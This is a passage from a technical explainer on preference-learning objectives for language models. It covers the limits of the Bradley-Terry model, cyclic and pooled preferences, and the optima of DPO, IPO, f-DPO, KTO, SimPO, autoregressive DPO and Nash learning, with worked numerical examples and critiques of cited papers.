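| Ordered (0.6, 0.6, 0.9) | −1.39 | 0.427 | 0.0178 | 0.0120 |

For the cycle, δ can be as close to 1/3 as we like, which gives a lower bound of almost 0.0178.

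A larger network doesn't help with this part of the error. It can compute a more complicated score, but it still produces one number per response, and differences between numbers always cancel around a triangle. For networks built from ReLU units, the paper proves that the approximation error shrinks towards zero with depth and width if the ideal scores are smooth enough, while the triangle-curl term stays the same. Removing it takes an objective that does not reduce each response to a score. (A policy family too limited to express the right scores causes a separate error.)

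A policy can have excess loss without getting comparisons wrong. The paper also defines contextual preference accuracy, how often the policy has shifted probability, relative to the reference, towards the response the judge prefers. The shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the ordered example the shortfall is zero, because the fitted scores favour the right response in every pair. In the cycle, an ideal predictor would be right 2/3 of the time on pairs of different responses, but any ranking must go against the majority on at least one pair, so it is right at most 5/9 of the time.

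### Pooling annotators

Pooled preferences can fail the triangle condition even if every annotator satisfies it. Suppose three equal groups of annotators each score their first choice 4, their second 2 and their third 0. The first group ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The first and third groups prefer A to B with probability 88%, and the second does so with probability 2%, so the average is 59%. By symmetry, the pool also prefers B to C and C to A with probability 59%.

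Pooling annotators can produce preferences that no score reproduces, even if the annotators don't disagree about the order. Suppose half of them score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference and choose at random. The pool then prefers A to B with probability 69%, and B to C with the same probability. Under Bradley-Terry, it should therefore prefer A to C with probability 83%, but the actual figure is 74%, because a mixed dataset averages the annotators' probabilities. Averaging their log-odds would preserve the triangle condition, because each annotator's log-odds sum to zero around the triangle and so their average does too.

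### Do richer representations make it worse?

A reward model usually turns a response into a list of features and then computes a score from them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that more detailed features have a drawback. They split the excess loss exactly into two terms. The embedding loss comes from responses with the same features, and the agreement cost comes from preferences, between responses with different features, that no score can reproduce.

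Suppose the features cannot distinguish A from C in the same cycle. The average preference between this merged response and B is 50%, because A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3. Equal scores fit this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess loss of 0.0378 is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.0378.

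Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for each term. As the features become more detailed, the bound on embedding loss can only fall and the bound on agreement cost can only rise. They extend the result to DPO in an appendix, but one constant there must be wrong. They put the embedding loss at no less than 8 times the mean squared error in the probabilities, compared with 2 times in the main text. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.020, which is less than 8 times the squared error, 0.080.

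Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on three sets of human preferences:

- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, which the researchers turned into pairwise preferences by comparing ratings.
- Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi by many users, which they converted into win probabilities.
- MT-Bench contains human judgments of multi-turn dialogues with language models.

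They embedded the jokes, sushi types and dialogues with two pretrained sentence encoders, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one score to each group of items that the embedding could not separate. They plotted the results as curves without giving numerical values. As the number of dimensions increased, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose on all three datasets, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

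That last finding is weaker than it looks. If more dimensions only split existing groups, as the theory assumes, the fitted model can always give both halves of a split group their old score. The lowest attainable loss therefore never rises, and in the cycle it stays at 0.0378. When the total goes back up, the cause is probably the way the researchers fitted the scores, by gradient descent with a shrinking step size. For DPO, they didn't retrain but averaged one fixed policy's implicit rewards within each group, so those curves don't show what DPO training would reach. The experiments support the split into two terms, but they don't give a reason to choose a coarser model.

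### What DPO fits instead

When no scores reproduce the preferences, minimising the DPO loss finds the scores that come closest. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the excess loss, which measures the remaining mismatch, is the average KL divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that nobody compares don't affect the fit.

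In the cycle, the winner therefore depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose the judges compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A. Scores that put A log 2 above B, and B log 2 above C, fit these two preferences exactly. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO gives A a probability of 57%, B 29% and C 14%, although two thirds of the judges would prefer C to A. If the missing comparison is A with B instead, B comes first, and if it is B with C, C comes first.

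If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank responses by their actual average win rate against a random opponent. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, so the response's average predicted probability of winning equals its actual average. Since the predicted average rises with the response's score, a higher score means a higher actual win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count, and Dong and colleagues credit the connection to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024).

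The Borda winner can lose to another response in a direct comparison. Suppose 55% of judges prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. If all pairs are equally common, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, so B is the Borda winner even though a majority prefers A to B. DPO from a uniform reference with β = 1 then gives B a probability of 52%, A 34% and C 14%. This isn't obviously wrong, since B's large margin over C may show that B is reliably good. But the order of A and B depends on how often C is sampled. A scores higher than B if C makes up less than one ninth of the sampled responses.

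Pukdee and colleagues used synthetic data to test what happens as the dataset grows. They started with Bradley-Terry preferences among 16 items and altered them so that no scores could reproduce them, but the closest scores stayed the same. They trained small networks on both versions. In the table, "score error" is the root-mean-square distance from the closest scores, and "probability error" is the mean absolute error in the predicted preferences, in percentage points.

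| Comparisons | Score error, BT data | Probability error, BT data | Score error, altered data | Probability error, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 6.9 | 0.253 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 4.3 | 0.150 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 2.8 | 0.073 | 6.6 |

More data brought the networks closer to the best scores in both cases. On the altered data, they still mispredicted preferences by 6.6 points on average after 131,072 comparisons.

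A developer who generates the pairs can avoid the problem by drawing the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt independently from two fixed distributions. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the resulting preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. The Olmo 3 pairs met this condition before filtering. Pairs in which someone edited a rejected response to make the chosen one do not meet it, because the two texts depend on each other. The preferences in such pairs may still satisfy the triangle condition, but this proof does not guarantee it.

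Which pairs people compare also matters because comparisons of one sort of response may reveal little about another. Pukdee and colleagues trained score functions on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. They also computed each dataset's "connectivity", which is high if any two score functions that differ on the test responses must also differ on the training pairs. Training on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. Training on SHP, which has smaller score differences but much higher connectivity, gave 78.4%, and training on UltraFeedback's own data gave 82.2%. A separate reward model had relabelled the test pairs, so the experiment measures transfer between datasets and cannot reveal cycles in human preferences.

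### The cost to average welfare

Even an exact fit to pooled preferences may serve the users badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds equal to k times the difference in their utilities. (The paper writes β for k, but this β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, across populations of users, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

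Suppose there are two responses and k = 5. For 30% of users, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 70%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.2. The minority chooses A 99% of the time. The majority cares less and chooses B only 73% of the time, which still brings A's overall win rate down to 48.6%. DPO with a negligible KL penalty then always produces B, with an average utility of 0.14, when A would have given 0.30. With only two responses there is no triangle, and a Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled preferences exactly. Utility is lost because the win rate poorly reflects how much each user cares.

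Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)), which is 2.53 for k = 5. Without a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about k and at most of order k². With a limit, it can grow exponentially in k, and it has no bound in terms of k if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback, whose goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average, has a distortion of about k/2 in all these settings. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much welfare DPO loses with real users.

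### Choices among more than two responses

Some developers ask annotators to pick the best of several responses. The Plackett-Luce model then adds another assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which says that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B does not depend on the other options. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people like dogs and half like cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half of the choices. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers between "cat" and "feline" and leave "dog" at 1/2. Under IIA, however, "dog" and "cat" must remain equally popular, so if "feline" is as popular as "cat", all three get 1/3.

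For reward learning and DPO, the failures in the paper require queries with at least three responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer one type of response and 40% prefer another, and a query contains two responses of the more popular type and one of the other. Each of the two gets 30% of the choices and the third gets 40%, so the less popular type receives a higher reward, by log(4/3). With one response of each type, the more popular type correctly receives the higher reward, by log(3/2).

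Xu and colleagues work out when this reverses the result. In their simulation, the reference policy produces the popular type 80% of the time and also supplies the responses in the queries. With two responses per query, DPO favours the type that more than 50% of people like. Good responses compete with each other more as the reference policy produces more of them, so with four responses per query, a type that makes up 80% of the responses needs the support of more than 66% of people. If only 60% like it, the trained policy almost always produces the type that most people don't want.

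Two other methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward, without dividing by the reference probability. If 60% of people prefer the popular type, any popular response must be 1.5 times as probable as any unpopular one. With 10 popular and 100 unpopular responses, the popular type gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the probability, and adding paraphrases of the unpopular ones would lower this further. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which pushes the chosen response's probability above the rejected one's by a margin, has the same weakness. DPO avoids it in this example because its reward is relative to the reference policy. With β = 1, the popular type's share rises from 80% under the reference policy to 86%, however many unpopular responses share the remaining probability.

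To test the effect on a real network, Xu and colleagues trained reward models based on Google's PaLM 2 XXS on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. After training on 800 queries with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. With three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer per query, accuracy fell below 50%, as expected, since three answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used simulated annotators and only one prompt, though the researchers report similar results for others. It also tested a reward model rather than DPO, but DPO fits the same choice model,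 so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

### How much does this matter for real preferences?

Counting cycles in a dataset overstates the problem. Suppose three responses are equally good and someone judges each pair once. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic even though the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Datasets with a single pair per prompt cannot show a violation, because they never compare all three pairs in a triple. If a reward model labels the pairs by always picking the response with the higher score, its choices can never form a cycle.

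Dong and colleagues' curves show an agreement cost above zero on all three datasets, which is evidence that pooled human preferences deviate from the Bradley-Terry model. But two of the datasets cover jokes and sushi, which are very different from a language model's answers. MT-Bench is closer, but it probably has too few judgments per pair to rule out chance as the source of much of the agreement cost.

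Preferences like the ordered example make DPO's probabilities somewhat less accurate but don't change its ranking. Cycles are more serious, as are cases where the Borda winner differs from the majority's choice, because how pairs are sampled can then determine which response the policy favours. Both are most likely where groups of users want different things. Asking annotators to choose from longer lists adds a risk that developers can avoid by using pairs.

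A developer can test the condition by collecting repeated judgments on all three pairs for some prompts. With 100 judgments on each pair, the sum of the log-odds in the ordered example has a standard error of about 0.44. That is small enough to detect the violation of 1.39, but not to reliably detect a violation half that size.

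## What can related objectives represent?

DPO follows from two choices, the Bradley-Terry model of preference and the KL penalty. Changing either gives a different loss, and researchers have proposed many. Most of these losses can represent the same rewards as DPO, but they match each reward to a different policy than DPO does.

The formulas here omit the prompt and use u(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The DPO loss for a preference pair is then −log σ(βh), where h = log u(y_w) − log u(y_l).

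### ΨPO: working from preference probabilities

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the preference probabilities instead of a reward. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that judges prefer y to y′. Their objective, ΨPO, maximises

average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, the opponent y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The average over opponents plays the part of a reward, so the optimal policy has the familiar form:

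π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp( g(y)/β ) / Z, where g(y) is the average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) over opponents.

Suppose Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ), which turns a probability into log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the opponents' average reward. That average is the same for every y, so the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

Log-odds have no upper limit, which is a problem when preferences are deterministic. If judges always prefer y to y′, the log-odds are infinite and the optimal policy never produces y′. A larger β is meant to keep the policy closer to the reference, but it does not change this result.

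This problem can arise even when preferences only look deterministic in the data. If 80% of judges prefer y, three judgments will all favour it 51% of the time, and a single judgment per comparison will always look deterministic. Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF suffers less from this. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit such data exactly, but in practice regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

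### IPO: rewarding the average win rate

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is the special case Ψ(q) = q. The reward g(y) is then simply the average win rate of y against opponents from μ, and

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp( win rate of y / β ) / Z.

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so IPO training can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/β). Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform, and judges always prefer the first response. Half of each response's comparisons are against itself and count as ties, so the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

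The loss needs nothing but preference pairs:

( h − 1/(2β) )².

Each judgment pulls the gap h towards a fixed, finite target, either 1/(2β) or −1/(2β) depending on the direction of the judgment. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, the least-squares fit sets log u(y) to the win rate divided by β, plus a constant. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), instead gives the loss as (βh − 1)², which has a target of 1/β and is equivalent to halving β. The survey also uses the name ΨPO for a different family of losses, Ψ(βh), so formulas from the two papers are not interchangeable.

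Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three responses with one judgment per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO put all the probability on A for every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. With a uniform reference and β = 1, IPO's formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

The same penalty weight β can give different probabilities in DPO and IPO. In the example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, IPO with β = 1 and equally common opponents gives probabilities of 0.570, 0.279 and 0.152. DPO gives these probabilities when β is about 5.

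The derivation of IPO does not use the Bradley-Terry model, so its optimum exists for any preferences, including cyclic ones. In the three-way cycle with probabilities of 2/3, every response wins half of its comparisons, so IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. The result would be the same if the probabilities were 51% or 100%, so the trained policy does not represent the cycle.

An IPO policy can exactly reproduce only preferences that follow a linear pattern, p(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + β( log u(y) − log u(y′) ). If A beats B and B beats C with probability 60% each, this pattern requires A to beat C with probability 70%, while Bradley-Terry requires 69%. If the first two probabilities are 80%, Bradley-Terry requires 94% and the linear pattern requires an impossible 110%, so IPO cannot reproduce every set of Bradley-Terry preferences. The reward IPO learns also depends on which responses are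 compared, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds and DPO would recover the same reward from any sufficient set of pairs.

In another of the paper's tests, response 4 beats each of the three others 75% of the time. Response 1 beats response 2 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. At a penalty weight of 0.1, IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the 99% win rate. But DPO's exact optimum can't favour response 1 if all pairs are equally common, because DPO's fitted scores then have the same order as the average win rates, which are 75% for response 4 and 50% for response 1. Solving for the scores puts more than 99.9% of the probability on response 4. The reported result must come from an uneven sample of pairs or from the training run.

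### Replacing the KL penalty

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the Bradley-Terry model but changes the penalty. Its method, f-DPO, uses an f-divergence, which is the average of f(u(y)) over responses y from the reference policy. Here u(y) is the trained policy's probability of y divided by the reference policy's, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives DPO's KL penalty, which tends to concentrate the policy on a few good responses. Both Wang and colleagues and the survey by Liu and colleagues cite the resulting loss of diversity as the reason to look for other penalties.

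The derivation asks when the objective has no room for improvement. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so r(y) − βf′(u(y)) has the same value λ for every response that still has some probability. Hence

r(y) = βf′(u(y)) + λ.

The constant λ depends only on the prompt and cancels from comparisons, just as β log Z did. The loss is

−log σ( βf′(u(y_w)) − βf′(u(y_l)) ).

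The argument fails for a response whose probability has reached zero, because no more probability can leave it. Wang and colleagues rule this out with three conditions: π_ref is positive everywhere, f′ is invertible, and f′ has no value at zero. For divergences that meet the two conditions on f′, f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u goes to zero, so removing the last of a response's probability would never increase the objective. Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 all meet them. Total variation does not because its f′ takes only two values, and chi-squared does not because its f′ is finite at zero.

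With a finite set of responses, the divergences that pass can represent exactly as much as DPO. Lowering λ raises every u(y) smoothly from near zero without limit, so the total probability equals 1 at exactly one value of λ, and each reward class has one policy. That policy differs between divergences, as the three-response example shows for β = 1, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

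| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | u log u | log u + 1 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 0.746, 0.180, 0.075 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log( (u + 1)/2 ) | log( 2u/(1 + u) ) | 0.889, 0.092, 0.019 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 0.675, 0.255, 0.070 |
| Half chi-squared plus KL | (u − 1)²/2 + u log u | u + log u | 0.666, 0.246, 0.088 |

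Chi-squared happens to work here, but it fails at β = 0.5. The formula then requires u(A) to exceed u(B) by 1 and u(B) to exceed u(C) by 1. Even with u(C) = 0, A would need a probability of 1.0 and B a probability of 0.3, which total 1.3. The actual optimum gives A a probability of 0.8125, B 0.1875 and C zero. Recovering the rewards from that policy gives a gap of 0.625 between B and C instead of 1.

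Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, avoid the problem by adding the KL penalty to the chi-squared one. The logarithm restores the condition at zero. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code to replace log u with another function, which is u + log u for the weights in the last row of the table. The added u means that large increases in probability require much more reward. To become 100 times as probable relative to a response whose probability stays the same, a response needs an extra reward of 4.6β under KL and 103.6β under the mixture. This is meant to stop the policy from moving far towards responses that the data cover poorly.

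Wang and colleagues report that the choice of divergence lets developers trade reward against diversity, and that f-DPO achieves more reward than PPO-based methods for the same amount of divergence. Because β has a different scale for each divergence, a fair comparison requires tuning it separately for each.

### KTO: learning from single labelled outputs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, from *KTO* (2024), needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response, rather than pairs of responses. A company can collect these labels from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

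Let ρ = β log u(y) be the implicit reward, as in DPO, and let z be the reference point, which KTO sets to β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from π_ref. The loss is

w₊ × σ(z − ρ) for a good response and w₋ × σ(ρ − z) for a bad one,

where the weights w₊ and w₋ let developers treat gains and losses differently.

KTO thus assumes that a label compares one response with a standard, and that judges apply the same standard to all responses to a prompt. Such labels contain information that preference pairs lack. For example, if judges call every answer to an easy prompt good, they reveal that the rewards are high in absolute terms. The policy can't represent this, because its probabilities must sum to 1 and so cannot all rise together.

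We can work out what KTO's optimum expresses by supposing that a fraction g of judges call a response good. Treating z as fixed, the expected loss is a constant plus

σ(ρ − z) × ( (1 − g)w₋ − g w₊ ).

This is linear in σ(ρ − z), so the minimum lies at one end of the range. With equal weights, a response that fewer than half of the judges call good loses all its probability if another response has majority approval, whether the fraction is 49% or 1%. A logarithmic loss such as DPO's would have its minimum at ρ − z = log( g/(1 − g) ), which preserves the degree of approval. KTO's exact optimum preserves only whether approval is above or below the threshold. Training may stop well before reaching that optimum, because the gradient of σ shrinks as ρ moves away from z in either direction.

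Labels on single outputs also can't show that a judge's preferences are cyclic, because they contain no comparisons. A judge with cyclic preferences still has to apply some standard when labelling, and KTO learns from the labels that standard produces.

### SimPO: doing without the reference policy

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops π_ref and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward. Writing n(y) for the number of tokens in a response, Raheja and Pochhi give the loss as

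−log σ( (β/n(y_w)) log π(y_w) − (β/n(y_l)) log π(y_l) − γ ),

where γ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. The division by length is there to discourage padding.

It might seem that rewards of this form are more restricted than DPO's. With γ = 0 they aren't.

*On a finite set of responses, each with at least one token, every reward class contains exactly one reward function of the form (β/n(y)) log π(y).*

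To prove this, take any reward function r and look for a constant c such that (β/n(y)) log π(y) = r(y) + c. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = exp( n(y)( r(y) + c )/β ).

As c increases, the sum of these values over all responses rises continuously from zero to infinity. It equals 1 for exactly one c.

SimPO and DPO can therefore represent the same preferences, and what separates them is the policy that comes with each reward. DPO's policy maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty. SimPO's maximises

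expected reward + β × average of (1 − log π(y))/n(y),

which one can check by differentiating. The second term rewards spreading probability over many responses, but it counts for less when they are long, and it doesn't involve the starting model at all.

A high implicit reward under SimPO does not mean that the policy is likely to produce the response. In the three-response example, let A and C have one token each and B have ten, with β = 1. SimPO's optimal policy gives A 88.1%, C 11.9% and B only 0.001%, although judges prefer B to C 73% of the time and SimPO's implicit reward is correctly higher for B than for C, by 1. DPO gives B 17.3% and C 4.2%, regardless of length. The contrast is less worrying in real text, where any particular long response is improbable anyway and there are far more long responses than short ones.

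A positive margin γ also breaks the exact correspondence between scores and Bradley-Terry preferences. Suppose A is preferred to B 73% of the time, B to C 73%, and A to C 88%. These preferences fit Bradley-Terry with score gaps of 1, 1 and 2, but with γ = 1, the gaps that minimise the loss are 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88. No scores can produce all three, because the first two gaps add up to 3.30. The margin may still help in practice.

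### Autoregressive DPO: a comparison at every token

DPO adds up the implicit rewards of all the tokens and then applies the logistic function once. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, reverse the order. Let d_i be the implicit reward of the chosen response's i-th token minus that of the rejected response's i-th token. The two losses are

DPO: −log σ( Σ d_i )  and  ADPO: −Σ log σ( d_i ).

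The second comes from a prefix-wise Bradley-Terry model. A prefix is the beginning of a response, up to some token. Each prefix has its own reward, r*. The probability of preferring y_w to y_l is the product, over positions i, of σ( r*(first i tokens of y_w) − r*(first i tokens of y_l) ). It is as if judges compared the responses after every token and y_w had to win each time.

This product is not an ordinary preference probability. If two responses have two tokens each and all rewards are equal, each response wins at both positions with probability 1/4. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that each response wins at one position, an outcome that real data never contain. Given that one response wins at every position, the probability that it is y_w is σ( Σ d_i ), which is again DPO's formula.

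The derivation also depends on removing a normalising constant, and here each prefix has its own. Oi and colleagues treat two prefix rewards as equivalent if they differ by a function f of the tokens before the latest one. Comparing two responses at position i therefore leaves the difference f(earlier tokens of y_w) − f(earlier tokens of y_l). This is zero while the earlier tokens match, but usually not after the responses diverge.

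The paper's appendix defines the loss using a reward from which f has already been subtracted, so it does not show that f cancels. The formula is correct for normalised rewards, but unlike in DPO, normalisation is not harmless, because two equivalent prefix rewards can now imply different preferences.

Suppose responses consist of two tokens, each A or B, with β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses uniformly at random. The first token has a reward of 0. The second, whichever token it is, has a reward of 2 after A and 0 after B. Under the prefix-wise model, a second token after A beats one after B with a probability of 88%. Normalisation makes all the rewards zero, so the predicted probability becomes 50%. No other policy can reproduce the whole pattern either, because both second-token probabilities after A would have to be e² times those after B, yet each pair must sum to 1.

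The same example contradicts the paper's claim that ADPO preserves the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. The return is 2 for any response that starts with A, so the optimal policy starts with A 88% of the time. ADPO's distribution normalises the prefix reward at each token without accounting for later tokens, so it starts with A only 50% of the time. The appendix's derivation gives the right optimum because it normalises over whole responses.

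The paper's main theorem, that an autoregressive policy can represent every reward for complete responses, is nevertheless true. It already follows from the theorem for DPO, because any distribution over responses factors into token probabilities. But the claim that the reward can be divided between prefixes in any way is false. The division has to include the change in future value, as DPO's token rewards do.

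Although its theory is imperfect, ADPO did better than DPO in the paper's experiments. Oi and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested them on 500 harder problems (MATH500). Their main version splits each response into 256 segments and compares segments instead of single tokens. DPO is the special case in which the whole response is one segment.

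| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | MATH500, DPO | MATH500, ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4 | 68.1 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.0 | 78.3 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.0 | 88.1 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 67.8 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 33.4 |

Results varied by less than one percentage point between training runs. But MATH500 has only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 2 points, and the gains there are convincing mainly because all four are in the same direction. Splitting responses into just two segments slightly lowered GSM8K accuracy for two of the models. The gains also depend on β. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, ADPO's lead was 6.1 points at β = 0.5 but only 1.0 at β = 1.5. Gemma's average response length on MATH500 grew from 895 to 2,192, so longer reasoning may explain part of its improvement.

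Oi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with all parameters trainable to check that the gains did not depend on LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters. ADPO again outscored DPO, by 3.0 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH500. But the DPO scores here are identical to those from the LoRA experiment to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers reused them.

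They also trained a Llama 3 8B chat model on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges the answers, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% before preference training, 40.3% with DPO, 44.7% with SimPO and 45.8% with ADPO. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so SimPO and ADPO both clearly beat DPO, but the gap between them could be due to chance. The ADPO score is also the highest among several segment sizes tried on the same test. On GSM8K, ADPO took at most 5.7% more training time than DPO.

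A likely reason for the gains is that ADPO weights the gradient separately at each position. In DPO, once the total gap in implicit reward is large, the gradient becomes weak at every token, including tokens where the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward. ADPO keeps the gradient strong at those tokens.

### Games instead of scores

Every objective discussed so far gives each response a number, so none of them can represent a cycle of preferences. A general preference model takes two responses as input and outputs the probability that judges prefer the first. It doesn't have to satisfy the triangle condition, but it provides no reward to maximise.

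Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy that produces a response, and the player whose response the judges prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which Raheja and Pochhi define as a policy that wins at least as often as it loses against every other policy. Such a policy always exists when the number of responses is finite, though it may have to choose among responses at random.

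In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When all pairs are equally common, DPO again stays at the reference policy. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model does too, because the two methods share an optimum. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, provided a best fit exists. An opponent who always answers C beats this policy 62% of the time. The Nash policy chooses each response with probability 1/3, and no opponent can beat it more than half of the time.

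The Nash policy does not depend on how often judges compare each pair. In the Borda example, where DPO favours B although a majority prefers A to each of the others, the Nash policy always produces A. When the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and one response has the highest reward, the Nash policy likewise produces only that response. In practice, therefore, the game also needs a KL penalty. The equilibrium then satisfies

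π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( win rate of y against π / β ) / Z.

This is IPO's formula with opponents drawn from the policy. For the cycle with β = 0.1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 63%, 7% and 30%. C gains probability because it beats the common response A, and B loses probability because A beats it.

Since π appears on both sides, developers have to solve the equation by iteration. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, estimates their win rates against one another, and raises the probability of those that win more than half of the time. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep cycling too. C becomes more probable while A is common, then B becomes more probable because it beats C, and so on. The average policy over many rounds approaches the equilibrium even if the latest policy does not. A more recent method, EGPO, makes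 the latest policy itself converge, according to Raheja and Pochhi.

All this brings back much of the work that DPO removed, because training needs a preference model and a supply of fresh responses. Comparing 16 responses with one another takes 120 evaluations of a preference model that reads two at a time, whereas a reward model needs 16 evaluations, one per response.

Zhang and colleagues proposed preference embeddings, which reduce the number of evaluations by turning each response into a vector. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring a response with vector (a₁, a₂) to one with vector (b₁, b₂) are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. Vectors of the form (r, 1) give a difference of scores, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. Three vectors of length 0.895, spaced 120° apart, give log-odds of log 2 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which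 reproduces the cycle exactly. The developer evaluates each response once and calculates all 120 comparisons from the vectors, but still has to find the equilibrium.

Learning from general preferences also requires data with broader coverage. Huang and colleagues show that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. They prove that no method can offer the corresponding guarantee for Nash equilibria under general preferences. Their self-play version of χPO needs a stronger condition on the data.

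### The objectives side by side

In the table, r is a reward, ρ = β log u is DPO's implicit reward, and rewards may differ by a constant for each prompt.

| Objective | Loss | Preference model | Reward it expresses | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Bradley-Terry | β log u | π_ref × exp(r/β), normalised |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | None needed for the optimum; linear for an exact fit | β log u, equal to the average win rate | π_ref × exp(win rate/β), normalised |
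| f-DPO | −log σ( βf′(u_w) − βf′(u_l) ) | Bradley-Terry | βf′(u) | The policy for which βf′(u) = r − λ |
| χPO | As f-DPO, with f′(u) = u + log u | Bradley-Terry | β(u + log u) | As f-DPO, with large increases in probability more costly |
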